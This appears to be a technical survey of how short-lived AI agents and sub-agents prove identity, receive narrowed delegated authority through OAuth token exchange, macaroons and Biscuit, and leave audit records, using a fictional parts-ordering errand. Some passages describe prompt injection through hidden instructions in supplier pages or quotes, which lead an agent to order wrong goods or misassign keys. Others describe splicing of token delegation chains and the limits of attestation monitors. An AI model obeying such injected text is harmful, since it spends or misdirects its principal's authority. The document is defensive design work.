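Two of its open issues affect security directly. The grant is a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires, and the editors haven't decided whether to require proof of possession. They also haven't decided whether a server must refuse a grant it has already accepted. Separately, anyone who takes over the platform's issuer address, or the domain name beneath it, controls what every service that trusts the platform will accept.

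The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not for a user or another principal, though the grant is meant to be combined with delegation mechanisms. A sub-agent could use the grant to read a distributor's price list under the platform's own permissions, but not to show that Ana had authorised an order. The grant wouldn't work at all if the distributor had never registered the platform.

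### Whether issuers are too slow

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino complained that agents would be gone before their certificates arrived. Prakash (2026) later makes a more specific objection in *AIP*, which proposes a new identity protocol for agents. Prakash argues that the delay in issuing certificates makes SPIFFE incompatible with short-lived agents, but doesn't time SPIRE. The benchmarks compare AIP with unauthenticated requests and ordinary signed tokens.

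The objection can be tested with Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Suppose a very large platform has 200,000 live agents that last 30 seconds each. It must start 200,000 ÷ 30, or about 6,700, agents every second, and if each needs its own credential, the issuer must produce them at that rate.

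Published figures for issuers vary widely. Let's Encrypt, the only public certificate authority in the comparison, was frequently issuing ten million certificates a day in late 2025, according to its parent organisation, ISRG. *Preparing to Issue 200 Million Certificates in 24 Hours* (Aas, 2021) describes how it prepared in case it had to replace every certificate in a day. Entrust's *Transactions per second* covers a conventional company certificate authority that keeps its signing key in a hardware module. ZITADEL's *machine jwt profile grant* reports an older test of an OAuth server, and Cloudflare's *Scaling and benchmarking* measures only signing.

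| What was measured | Rate per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public certificates, late 2025 | about 116 | ISRG |
| Public certificates, emergency target | about 2,300 | Aas |
| Company certificate authority, minimum hardware | 10 to 25 | Entrust |
| OAuth tokens from two small containers | 193 | ZITADEL |
| Elliptic-curve signatures, one processor core | over 10,000 | Cloudflare |
| AIP tokens created locally, by programming language | about 11,600 (Python) or 55,600 (Rust) | Prakash |

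The 116 reflects demand from websites, not a limit, but even the emergency target is only about a third of 6,700. Regardless of capacity, a public authority is the wrong issuer for this job. It checks that an applicant controls a domain name, and browsers worldwide then accept the certificate. A quote-collecting sub-agent has no domain name and will never interact with most of those browsers.

A local issuer can skip that check, and signing takes little computation. By Cloudflare's figure, one processor core could sign more than 6,700 credentials a second. With RSA, an older type of signature, the same machine signed about 200 a second per core and would need 34 cores to match that rate. HashiCorp's *PKI secrets engine considerations* notes that RSA keys are also much slower to create than elliptic-curve keys. SPIRE uses elliptic-curve keys for workloads by default, according to SPIFFE's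 *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

Every SPIRE helper checks in with the server every five seconds, and SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* identifies the resulting database lookups as the biggest bottleneck. Its sizing guidance stops at 10,000 registered workloads and 5,000 helpers, for which it suggests eight servers with 16 cores each. If the platform with 200,000 agents registered each instance, it would need twenty times as many entries and would have to replace all of them every 30 seconds. None of the published figures shows SPIRE doing that. A new entry might also take up to five seconds to reach the right machine, which is a sixth of the agent's life.

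The platform needs fewer certificates if instances of the same kind share an identity. With 100 agents on each machine, 200,000 agents need 2,000 machines. If each machine holds one shared certificate and replaces it every half hour, the platform needs about one new certificate per second. Uber does roughly this, with 4,500 services spread over its machines and identities registered in advance for groups of machines. So Prakash's objection is wrong for shared identities and for locally signed tokens. It is partly valid for SPIRE with a separate registration for each instance, which is unfortunately the arrangement that would tell Ana's sub-agents apart.

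Average rates also hide bursts of demand. Ana's 200 sub-agents need fewer than seven new credentials a second when averaged over half a minute, which even Entrust's smallest configuration could supply. But they all start at once, so at ten certificates a second, the last sub-agent would wait 20 seconds and have ten seconds left to work. Certificates that are already on the machine avoid the queue. Defakto sells a SPIFFE issuer that signs every credential on demand, so each one requires a request to the server, and a slow server would delay the whole batch.

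The receiving service may be the tighter constraint. In the Workload Authorization Grant, each new agent creates a record at the authorization server. If all 6,700 agents a second went to one server, it would gain about 576 million records a day. Carleton and colleagues suggest that servers cap the number of new agents from each platform. This protects the server but could turn away legitimate sub-agents during a burst.

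### Are agents ordinary workloads?

Prakash also objects that SPIFFE needs dedicated servers and attestation machinery, and that it doesn't carry an identity between the protocols agents use to call tools and to talk to one another. The servers and machinery are a burden for somebody who runs a few agents on a laptop, but much less of one for a company that already runs SPIRE. The second objection is fair, although it has more to do with connecting protocols than with agents being short-lived. Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for stable infrastructure.

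Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon's cloud business, argues instead that an agent is a workload and should use the tools that already authenticate workloads. He co-authored AIMS, a framework built on that idea, so he has a stake in it. But SPIRE's history supports him on the narrow question of short lifetimes. Containers that live for seconds were a problem before AI agents were, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* describes SPIRE as a way to supply credentials to such workloads.

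Agents differ from ordinary workloads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent chooses its actions based on inputs its developer never saw and can delegate to other agents. Lombardo also lists the first difference and adds that a single task often crosses several trust domains. These differences are good reasons to limit an agent's permissions more tightly, but they don't make it harder to establish which process is calling, and Lombardo seems to be right on that question.

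### Keys that agents make for themselves

An agent could also skip the issuer and make its own key pair, as Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino propose. In AIP's version for short-lived agents, the public key is the identifier, so a supplier can check a signature without looking anything up. The supplier learns that the sender holds the matching private key. It can also recognise a key it has seen before, but that doesn't help with Ana's sub-agent, which won't return.

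Decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identities that don't depend on one platform's login system, have the same gap. Prakash notes that a verifier still needs an outside reason to trust them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that they don't by themselves establish legal authority or show that an agent has not been modified since it received its credentials. *AgentDID* (2026) fills the gap with issuers who sign claims about an agent. One example credential records a score of 0.785 on a test of planning and tool use. The supplier then has to decide whether to trust the tester, which is more useful than deciding whether to trust a random number, but the agent again depends on an issuer, which it was trying to avoid.

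A parent agent can issue credentials to its sub-agents. In AIP, the parent makes a key pair for each sub-agent, signs a statement that names the new key and narrows the sub-agent's authority, and sets a lifetime, typically a few minutes. Signing took about half a millisecond on average in Prakash's test with a live language model, so Ana's purchasing agent could sign the statements for all 200 sub-agents in about a tenth of a second. AIP lets longer-lived agents publish their keys on their organisation's domain, so the distributor could follow the signatures from the sub-agent to the purchasing agent and on to Ana's company.

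In this design, the parent makes the sub-agent's private key, so it can keep a copy and sign as the sub-agent. If the wrong seals arrive, no one can tell from the signature on the order whether the parent or the sub-agent placed it. The sub-agent could instead make the key pair itself and send the parent only the public key, which would take almost no extra work.

The larger weakness is that the parent's signature is only evidence of what the parent claims, whereas SPIRE's certificate is based on a check by the platform. The purchasing agent can claim that a key belongs to a quote collector when it belongs to something else. A prompt injection might cause it to do this, and its own certificate would still be valid. A sensible combination would be for the platform to attest to the purchasing agent and the type of process it starts, and for the purchasing agent to supply the identifier that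 distinguishes each sub-agent.

### What attestation cannot show

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Some processors can close part of this gap with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that nobody can extract from the chip. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), this proves to someone who can't inspect the machine that the expected program is running.

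The distant party still has to know what code to expect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that if an agent's code is secret, a hash proves which code ran but not that the code can be trusted. Ana's company is unlikely to publish the code of an agent that negotiates its prices. The survey describes a solution in which a language model audits the secret code inside the protected area and the hardware ties the audit's result to the code's hash. The distributor would then depend on the quality of the audit.

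*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the evidence must cover the model, the tools and the other agents involved in each job, as well as the code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a simple version of this check. Just before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the agent if anything differs. That would catch a swapped model or edited instructions. But the monitor doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later in other organisations, and the comparison happens inside the same program, so an outsider receives no signed evidence of it.

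Even if the distributor had proof of the exact model, instructions, tools and machine behind the order for pump seals, it couldn't predict what the agent would do next. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave. Ana's agent also reads material from every supplier it contacts, and that material didn't exist when the platform checked the software.

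*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on shared high-performance computers that uses an agent's actions as evidence. AEGIS checks the observed actions against constraints that follow from the agent's authorised job, and attests to the result. It also looks for patterns across several agents on the same cluster, which could matter when 200 sub-agents each do something harmless but the combined effect is harmful. This evidence builds up as an agent works, so a sub-agent that starts, places one order and exits has no earlier actions for the distributor to examine when the order arrives.

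## Delegation, impersonation and the record each leaves

Even if the sub-agent that found the pump seals proves which program it is and whose platform runs it, the distributor still doesn't know whether Ana allowed it to buy anything. If the sub-agent impersonates Ana, it presents a token that names only her, and the distributor's log will show the order as if she had placed it herself. If it acts as her delegate, the token names Ana as the person who granted the authority and the sub-agent as the one using it, so the log can record both.

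### What impersonation hides

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), the IETF standard for trading one token for another, describes both delegation and impersonation. An impersonator gets all of a person's rights within some context, and nobody there can tell the two apart. The crude way to impersonate Ana is to copy her token. An authorization server can also allow impersonation deliberately by issuing a new token that names only Ana, and it can restrict that token to a narrow scope, a short time or a single use.

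An impersonating agent isn't necessarily more powerful than a delegated one. A token good for one purchase of up to 200 euros limits the damage no matter whom it names. With impersonation, though, if Ana says she never ordered the seals, the distributor can't tell from its records whether the buyer was Ana, her purchasing agent, any of 200 sub-agents or a thief. Her company's authorization server may have recorded that it issued the token to an agent, but Jones and colleagues don't require anyone in the system to know that impersonation is happening.

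South wants agents to prove what their users have delegated to them, and to remain distinguishable from those users, instead of impersonating them. That seems the right default, but some older purchasing systems can record only a user, not an agent acting for one. A company with such a system can let the agent appear as the user, in which case the record doesn't show that an agent was involved. It can also give the agent its own employee account, but then the record omits the user who delegated the task.

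Many OAuth tokens already contain a client identifier alongside the user's name, so the distributor might learn which platform was involved. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes tokens that separately identify the registered application, the principal who gave the authority and the actor using it. For the seals, these would be the agent platform, Ana and the sub-agent (number 137 in the rest of this example).

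### Token exchange, from one hop to three

Ana's purchasing agent starts with a token that represents Ana. Under RFC 8693, it can obtain one that names them both:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the agent.
2. It also names the service it wants to use and the access it needs.
3. The server authenticates the agent, validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Ana's token may include a statement of who may act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
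4. The server issues a new token with Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The agent presents this token to the service, which can check both names.

After this one hop, the relevant fields look like this, where "sub" is the subject, "act" the actor and "aud" the service that should accept the token:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "supplier-portal",
  "scope": "orders",
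  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

If the agent leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation. Even if it includes one, the server decides whether to name the agent in the new token.

Now let sub-agent 137 exchange this token for its own, and let the distributor's sales agent exchange that one in turn to reserve the seals at the warehouse. Assume for the moment that everyone uses the same authorization server. After three hops the warehouse receives:

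```json
{
  "sub": "ana@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "warehouse",
  "scope": "reserve-stock",
  "act": {
    "sub": "distributor-sales-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sub-agent-137",
      "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the history runs inwards to the purchasing agent, which acted first. Ana remains the subject throughout.

Listing who may act for Ana in her token works poorly when agents start other agents. The token can name the purchasing agent, but sub-agent 137 doesn't exist yet when she approves the errand. A later token could name a type of agent, such as "quote-collector", and the server would then accept any of the 200 sub-agents.

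An exchange also leaves the old token valid. Once all 200 sub-agents have their own tokens, up to 202 can be valid at once, including Ana's and the purchasing agent's. Cancelling one doesn't automatically cancel those that came from it.

### Why the warehouse must ignore earlier agents

When the warehouse decides whether to reserve the seals, it may consider Ana and the sales agent but not the earlier actors, sub-agent 137 and the purchasing agent. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions.

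As a result, if the distributor learns that Ana's purchasing agent has been leaking data, the warehouse can't refuse a request on the grounds that the agent's name appears deep in the chain. Somebody has to stop the chain earlier, for instance by telling the authorization server to refuse further exchanges.

The rule is still sensible because the inner names are weak evidence. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, but nobody signs the individual handovers. When a server receives a token that contains a history, it can copy that history into the new token without having seen any of the steps. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026) describes how a dishonest intermediary could combine tokens from two chains and obtain a validly signed record of a handover that never happened.

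Limits must also go in the outer part of the token. The actor fields hold only identities, so a 5,000-euro ceiling written next to the purchasing agent's name would have no effect. Each exchange has to carry the ceiling over to the new token, and RFC 8693 has no rule that a new token must be as narrow as the old one. (Some designs let an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer at all.)

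Investigators will probably read the inner names anyway, because after an incident those names may be the only account of what happened. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for extending, disclosing and validating a chain. They propose six profiles, some of which only declare the chain while others let a recipient verify it. Theirs is one draft among many, and DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. If the distributor adopts one draft and Ana's company adopts another, the chain will still break between the two companies.

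### A separate token for the grant

With token exchange, a service must rely on the authorization server's assertion that Ana delegated anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate token for the grant. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, and uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A supplier could then check that Ana is a real user, that the agent is the one she chose, and that her grant covers pump parts.

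They also want to turn permissions in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. A service can't enforce "Buy pump parts, but nothing expensive" until it is translated into a list of product categories and a spending limit, and somebody still has to check that the translation matches what Ana meant.

The design fits the purchasing agent well, since Ana knows about it and can approve it. It is harder to apply to the 200 sub-agents, because each would need an identity token and a link to Ana's grant while she is doing something else. South and colleagues build their framework from familiar parts, which makes it easier to adopt, but it still has those parts' problem of getting a distributor to trust an issuer it has never dealt with.

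### Taking Ana's authority to another company

In reality, Ana's company and the distributor have separate authorization servers, and neither accepts the other's access tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, connect them with a signed grant:

1. Sub-agent 137 finds out which authorization server the distributor uses.
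2. It sends its own token to its company's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the distributor's server.
3. Its company's server checks the request and returns the signed grant.
4. The sub-agent presents the grant to the distributor's server.
5. The distributor's server checks the signature with a key it already trusts, identifies the subject and issues an access token of its own.
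6. The sub-agent places the order with that token.

The grant in their example lasts 60 seconds, twice as long as the sub-agent. They recommend addressing it to a single server, so the distributor can't take it to a third company and pose as the sub-agent there.

This mechanism is close to becoming a standard. In August, its draft was queued for publication as an RFC, and the IETF's approval notice refers to many implementations, including version 26.5 of the identity server Keycloak.

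A new distributor may still be unable to accept the request, because it must already trust the signing key of Ana's company and must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject, Ana. If it doesn't recognise her, somebody has to map her to something it does recognise, such as her company's customer account.

Either server may also rename, add or remove information on the way. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but withholds the account type. Ana's company could similarly keep the spending limit but replace her name with a purchasing code to protect her privacy. If the company also removes the purchasing agent's name, the distributor sees a shortened chain, and the full one remains only in the company's own records.

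The *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), or ID-JAG, is for two applications that rely on the same identity provider for single sign-on, which lets employees use one account for many applications. (JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) In the paper's example, an employee signs in to a wiki. The wiki exchanges proof of that sign-in for a signed grant from the identity provider, presents the grant to a chat application's authorization server, and gets a token to read the employee's chats. The employee doesn't have to approve the connection separately, because the company's administrators have set the policy.

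ID-JAG would suit Ana's agent when it uses online tools her company manages. The distributor probably doesn't let Ana sign in through her employer, so the agent would need the general mechanism there.

The grant must name the user and the client application, but naming the actor is optional. Parecki and colleagues also leave undefined what a server should do with an actor token. Two correct implementations could therefore leave different records of the same request, one naming sub-agent 137 and the other naming only Ana and the platform. In one of their examples, a five-minute grant yields a 24-hour access token. The token would last 2,880 times as long as a 30-second sub-agent, so this setting seems unsuitable to copy.

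If the chat application must then call a third application, it needs evidence of the earlier steps. McGuinness (2026) proposes providing this evidence in a short-lived signed statement in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The statement is tied to its sender and is mainly for services that share an identity provider.

### Transaction tokens inside the distributor

The order now passes through several of the distributor's programs, which check the stock, assess the buyer's credit and book a delivery. If the gateway forwards the sub-agent's access token to each program, an attacker who controls one of them can use that token to place other orders.

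In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the gateway exchanges the access token for one limited to a single transaction. The new token contains a transaction number, the subject, a narrow purpose and the details that must not change, such as 40 seals at a given price. A compromised stock program can't change 40 seals to 400 without invalidating the signature. These tokens should last minutes at most, and no service outside the distributor's trust domain may accept them.

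If the distributor needs a haulier to deliver the seals, it can't pass on the transaction token. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) would let the distributor's program exchange the token for a signed grant to the haulier. DeCock explains that the distributor's server would first remove internal details that the haulier shouldn't see.

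A transaction token doesn't tell the warehouse whether the request came through agents. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an individual draft from October, adds a section that names the agent that started the chain and the one that most recently requested a token, and counts all the agents in the chain so far, including those two. For Ana's order, the token service would proceed like this:

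1. When sub-agent 137 reaches the gateway, the service issues a token that names it as both the first and the latest agent, with a count of one.
2. When the sales agent takes over, it requests a replacement. The service leaves sub-agent 137 as the first agent, names the sales agent as the latest and raises the count to two.
3. The service may narrow the token's scope but never widen it, and it refuses a replacement once the count passes a set limit. This stops agents that keep calling each other in a loop.

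The token can also contain an assurance level, which is the lowest rating of any agent in the chain. If the distributor rates sub-agent 137 "low" and its own sales agent "high", the level stays low. An outside agent therefore can't gain trust by sending its request through a respected internal one. This is a good way around the restriction in RFC 8693, because the warehouse can consider the history without interpreting a list of earlier agents' names.

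Raut's use of the actor field conflicts with RFC 8693. Raut keeps the field fixed at the agent that obtained the original access token, while RFC 8693 uses it for the current actor. A warehouse program written for RFC 8693 would therefore misattribute the sales agent's request to sub-agent 137. McGuinness complains about this kind of inconsistency between specifications.

The count is also only a minimum unless the distributor forces every agent to request a replacement token, because an agent that passes on its old token doesn't appear in the new section. Raut does keep the language model out of the process by requiring the surrounding software to request tokens and by barring credentials from any text the model reads or writes. A hidden instruction on a web page might still cause the model to order the wrong seals, but it couldn't make the model reveal a token that was never in its text.

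### Nine records out of nine thousand

Suppose Ana's errand uses all 4,000 tool calls that Moonshot AI advertises, each sub-agent makes 20 of them to a single supplier, and every supplier requires a signed grant. The errand then produces roughly the following records, excluding anything the suppliers' own agents do afterwards.

| Event | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the errand | 1 | Ana's company |
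| 201 agents start and stop | 402 | Ana's company |
| The agents receive their tokens | 201 | Ana's company |
| Sub-agents receive signed grants for suppliers | 200 | Ana's company |
| Suppliers issue access tokens | 200 | Suppliers |
| Sub-agents make calls | 4,000 | Ana's company |
| Suppliers receive calls | 4,000 | Suppliers |
| Total | 9,004 | |

Only nine of these explain the order for seals: Ana's approval, the start of the purchasing agent and of sub-agent 137, the tokens each received, the signed grant, the distributor's access token, and the order as each company logged it. Ana's company holds seven and the distributor holds two, so neither can fully reconstruct what happened alone.

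Finding the nine is easy if the records share identifiers. A transaction number can connect the entries within each company. The signed grant can connect entries between companies, because ID-JAG requires every grant to have a unique identifier. Ana's company would log that identifier when it issues the grant, and the distributor would log it next to the access token it issues in return. Without shared identifiers, an investigator would have to match timestamps, which is unreliable when 200 sub-agents send similar requests within half a minute.

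The entries must also contain the right facts. Raut lists a minimum for the distributor's token service, which sees every exchange inside its own domain:

- the transaction number and the time of the request
- the agent that made the request, and session identifiers if the agents supply them
- whether the token was new or a replacement
- the resulting count of agents

This minimum is a good start for establishing which agents took part, but it doesn't establish who allowed what. It omits each agent's scope and spending limit, so an investigator couldn't tell whether sub-agent 137 exceeded its permission or someone gave it too much. It also omits which agent handed over the task. In a single chain, the order of the entries supplies that information, but if several of the 200 sub-agents start their own helpers, an investigator can't tell from a count of three which sub-agent started which helper.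 Raut's tokens do list the workloads that requested them, but this helps only if each instance has its own name.

A useful record would therefore add the permission the agent received, the token it came from, the policy the server applied and the result of the action. It should also show which facts were verified. Raut warns that agents' own operators supply session identifiers without proof, so these identifiers can help an engineer find the right log file but shouldn't influence access decisions.

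### Logging and auditing

Programs write logs mostly so their owners can find faults. An auditor compares records with what somebody was supposed to do, and often has no reason to trust whoever wrote them.

If two of Ana's sub-agents each order parts for 3,000 euros, together they exceed the 5,000 euros she approved by 1,000 euros. Each order is below the 5,000-euro limit in its token, both suppliers accept, and every log entry is correct. An auditor can find the overspending only by adding up the orders and comparing the total with Ana's approval.

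An auditor also needs to know that no entries are missing. Raut recommends storage that reveals tampering, which would expose a later change to the distributor's log but not an order that the program never logged. Comparing the distributor's log with the supplier's could expose the missing order, because an entry that appears only in the supplier's log means that one of the logs is incomplete or wrong.

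The IETF discussed auditing at its San Francisco meeting in November, in a "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss a possible area of work before it forms a working group. According to the agenda, the aim was to discuss the scope and a draft charter, so the chairs excluded presentations of particular solutions. An architecture talk covered privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. The use cases came from end users, from companies setting up cloud services, and from auditing audio and text. Open discussion of the scope and charter took up 30 of the 90 minutes.

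It makes sense to settle the scope of such audits first, because the people who would run them want different things. Ana may want to know why she received the wrong seals, while her company's accountants want to know where the money went. A record complete enough for both would also reveal a great deal about Ana's work to anyone who obtained it.

### Why a traceable chain does not settle who pays

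If the wrong seals arrive, the nine records might prove that authority passed from Ana to the purchasing agent, then to sub-agent 137, and that sub-agent 137 placed the order. But they don't determine who bears the loss. The sub-agent may have misread a part number, the distributor may have listed the seals incorrectly, or a third company's web page may have contained a hidden instruction. All three can leave the same chain of valid tokens, but the law may treat them differently. Who bears the loss also depends on the companies' contracts and the platform's terms of service, which may have shifted the risk to its customers.

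In many legal systems, an order can bind a company even though its representative went beyond their instructions, if the company gave the seller good reason to believe that the representative had the authority to place it. Courts may have to decide how far this reasoning extends to software, which has no legal standing of its own.

A delegated token could affect the outcome by changing what the distributor knew. If the token showed a limit of 5,000 euros and the distributor accepted an order for 5,400, the distributor could hardly claim that it didn't know about the limit. If the agent had impersonated Ana, the distributor would have seen an order from her and might have had no reason to ask about limits. Ana's company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer delegation, in addition to security.

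The hardest disputes may concern what Ana asked for. South points out that clicking a button in conventional software leaves a clear record of what the user agreed to, whereas an agent may have to infer its authority from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. If Ana wrote "get the usual seals, and a few spares if they're cheap", the chain of tokens begins only after a program has turned her words into a permission. An investigator would also need the original message, and even with it, Ana and the distributor could reasonably disagree about how many spares count as a few.

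## How sub-agents receive narrower authority

Sub-agent 137 needs only a fraction of Ana's purchasing rights, and if it starts a helper to read one quote, the helper needs less still. *Attenuation* means narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next, so that no recipient gets more than the giver had. The authority left after n handovers is the original grant intersected with every restriction that anyone has added since:

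```
A(n) = A(0) ∩ R(1) ∩ R(2) ∩ … ∩ R(n)
```

A(0) is the set of requests that the original grant allows, and R(i) is the set of requests that satisfy the restriction added at handover i. A service should accept a request only if it belongs to all of these sets, so adding a restriction can remove allowed requests but never add any. For example, if a rogue agent adds "up to 50,000 euros" to a 5,000-euro grant, the limit is still 5,000 euros.

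Suppose Ana herself may order any parts for up to 20,000 euros per order. Three handovers could narrow her authority like this:

| Holder | Restriction added | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | none | Read quotes and order any parts, up to 20,000 euros per order |
| Purchasing agent | R(1): pump parts, up to 5,000 euros, until Friday | Read quotes for pump parts and order them within those limits |
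| Sub-agent 137 | R(2): this distributor, up to 400 euros, 60 seconds | The same, but only here, for 400 euros and for one minute |
| Quote reader | R(3): read quote 4471 only, 20 seconds | Read one quote |

If quote 4471 contains a hidden instruction to order a thousand seals, the quote reader has no authority to place the order. The quote reader could still pass the instruction on in its summary to sub-agent 137, which can place orders, but the loss from any one order is at most 400 euros.

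Attenuation guarantees that the quote reader gets no more authority than sub-agent 137, but a parent that adds no restrictions passes on everything it has. Somebody therefore has to choose the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems that match permissions to the meaning of the task. That matching may depend on a model, and a prompt injection could then lead to a poor choice. It seems safer for ordinary software around the agent to add fixed restrictions for each type of sub-agent.

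The formula also covers only restrictions that a service can test one request at a time. It doesn't cover a total limit shared by all 200 sub-agents, because enforcing that requires a running count.

### Asking the server or narrowing the token locally

An agent can ask the authorization server to exchange its token for a narrower one, or it can narrow the token itself. If it asks the server, the guarantee that the new token is narrower depends on the server's policy, as in any token exchange. The server can also refuse the request and keep a record of it. Each handover requires a round trip to the server, so Ana's errand would need 200 exchanges for the sub-agents and one more for every helper they start.

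*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares these options with a third, in which the parent keeps the token and forwards its sub-agents' requests. The sub-agents then have no credential to lose, but every request has to pass through the purchasing agent, and the distributor can't see which sub-agent made it.

Narrowing locally avoids the delay and works even when the server is down, but the server isn't notified of the new token. If sub-agent 137 creates a token for the quote reader, Ana's company has no record of it unless the software around sub-agent 137 writes one. It would be reasonable to use the server for the handover from Ana to the purchasing agent, which happens once and should be recorded centrally, and to narrow tokens locally for the burst of sub-agents.

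### How macaroons prevent a holder from removing restrictions

A macaroon is a bearer token whose holder can narrow the authority it grants. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that computes a short value from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose the distributor issues a macaroon for Ana's account. It chooses a secret root key K and a random identifier, and the signatures then develop as follows:

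```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, R1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, R2)
s3 = HMAC(s2, R3)
```

1. The distributor gives Ana's software the identifier and s0.
2. Ana's software uses s0 as the key to compute s1. It gives the purchasing agent the identifier, R1 and s1, but not s0.
3. The purchasing agent and sub-agent 137 do the same in turn. The quote reader ends up with the identifier, all three restrictions and s3.
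4. The quote reader presents these to the distributor, which finds K from the identifier and recomputes the chain. If the result equals s3, nobody has altered the restrictions.
5. The distributor checks the request against each restriction and accepts it only if all of them hold.

The quote reader can add a fourth restriction, because it has s3 and can use it as the next key. To remove R3, it would have to present s2, which it doesn't have and can't work out from s3, the hash that sub-agent 137 computed with s2. If it deletes or edits R1, every later signature changes, so the signature the distributor computes no longer matches the one the quote reader presents.

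This works only if each delegator hands over the newest signature and no earlier ones. If the quote reader can find s2 in sub-agent 137's memory, it has sub-agent 137's full authority.

A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation. The purchasing agent could add a restriction that Ana's company must confirm she is still logged in. The restriction contains a new key, encrypted once for the company's login service and once for the distributor. The login service checks Ana's session and uses the key to create a second, short-lived macaroon, which the distributor checks with its own copy of the key. The distributor needs no relationship with the login service and doesn't have to learn Ana's name.

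Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with any permissions. So each of Ana's suppliers would have to issue her company a macaroon before the errand began. That works for regular suppliers, but a new one would first have to set up an account for her, which is the problem short-lived agents already have with OAuth.

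Speed was the reason to accept this limitation. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature, and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. They concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption. Newer signature algorithms have considerably weakened the efficiency argument.

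Macaroons can work alongside OAuth. In his slides, Madden (2024) treats the usual OAuth fields, such as scope, intended recipient and expiry, as restrictions that a holder can add. If several expiry times apply, the earliest counts. But Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### Biscuit tokens that any service can verify

Biscuit, which began at the hosting company Clever Cloud, replaces the shared secret with key pairs and changes how agents write restrictions. In a macaroon, a restriction is a string of bytes, and according to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), every developer has to invent a way to encode and test it. Biscuit uses a form of Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules, so a restriction can be a condition such as "the price is at most 40,000 cents".

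Clever Cloud's first version combined all the signatures into one. The current software, the Eclipse Foundation's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*, uses a chain of separate signatures with Ed25519, a fast elliptic-curve algorithm. For Ana's errand the chain would work like this:

1. Ana's company writes her grant into a first block, together with a new public key. It signs both with its own long-term private key and attaches the new private key to the token.
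2. Ana's software writes R(1) into a second block with another new public key, and signs the block with the attached private key. It then replaces that private key with the newest one and passes the token to the purchasing agent.
3. The purchasing agent and sub-agent 137 add R(2) and R(3) in the same way.
4. The distributor checks the first block with the company's public key. That block contains the key for checking the second block, and so on to the end.

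If the quote reader cuts off the last block, the remaining token ends with a public key whose private half the reader never received. *Crate attenuable_jwt*, which documents a similar format, likewise explains that cutting off the end fails because using the token requires a signature from the private key that matches the last remaining block. A holder can also seal a Biscuit by replacing the attached private key with a final signature, so that nobody can extend the token.

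The distributor needs no secret to check any of this, so one token can work with every supplier that trusts Ana's company.

However, the blocks don't identify who added them. Biscuit signs them with throwaway keys, so a signature proves that someone who held the token added R(3), but not that sub-agent 137 did.

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, which wrap an existing credential in restrictions such as read-only access to one project folder. Prakash points out that the proposal builds on macaroons but includes no protocol or implementation.

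### The Agent Identity Protocol

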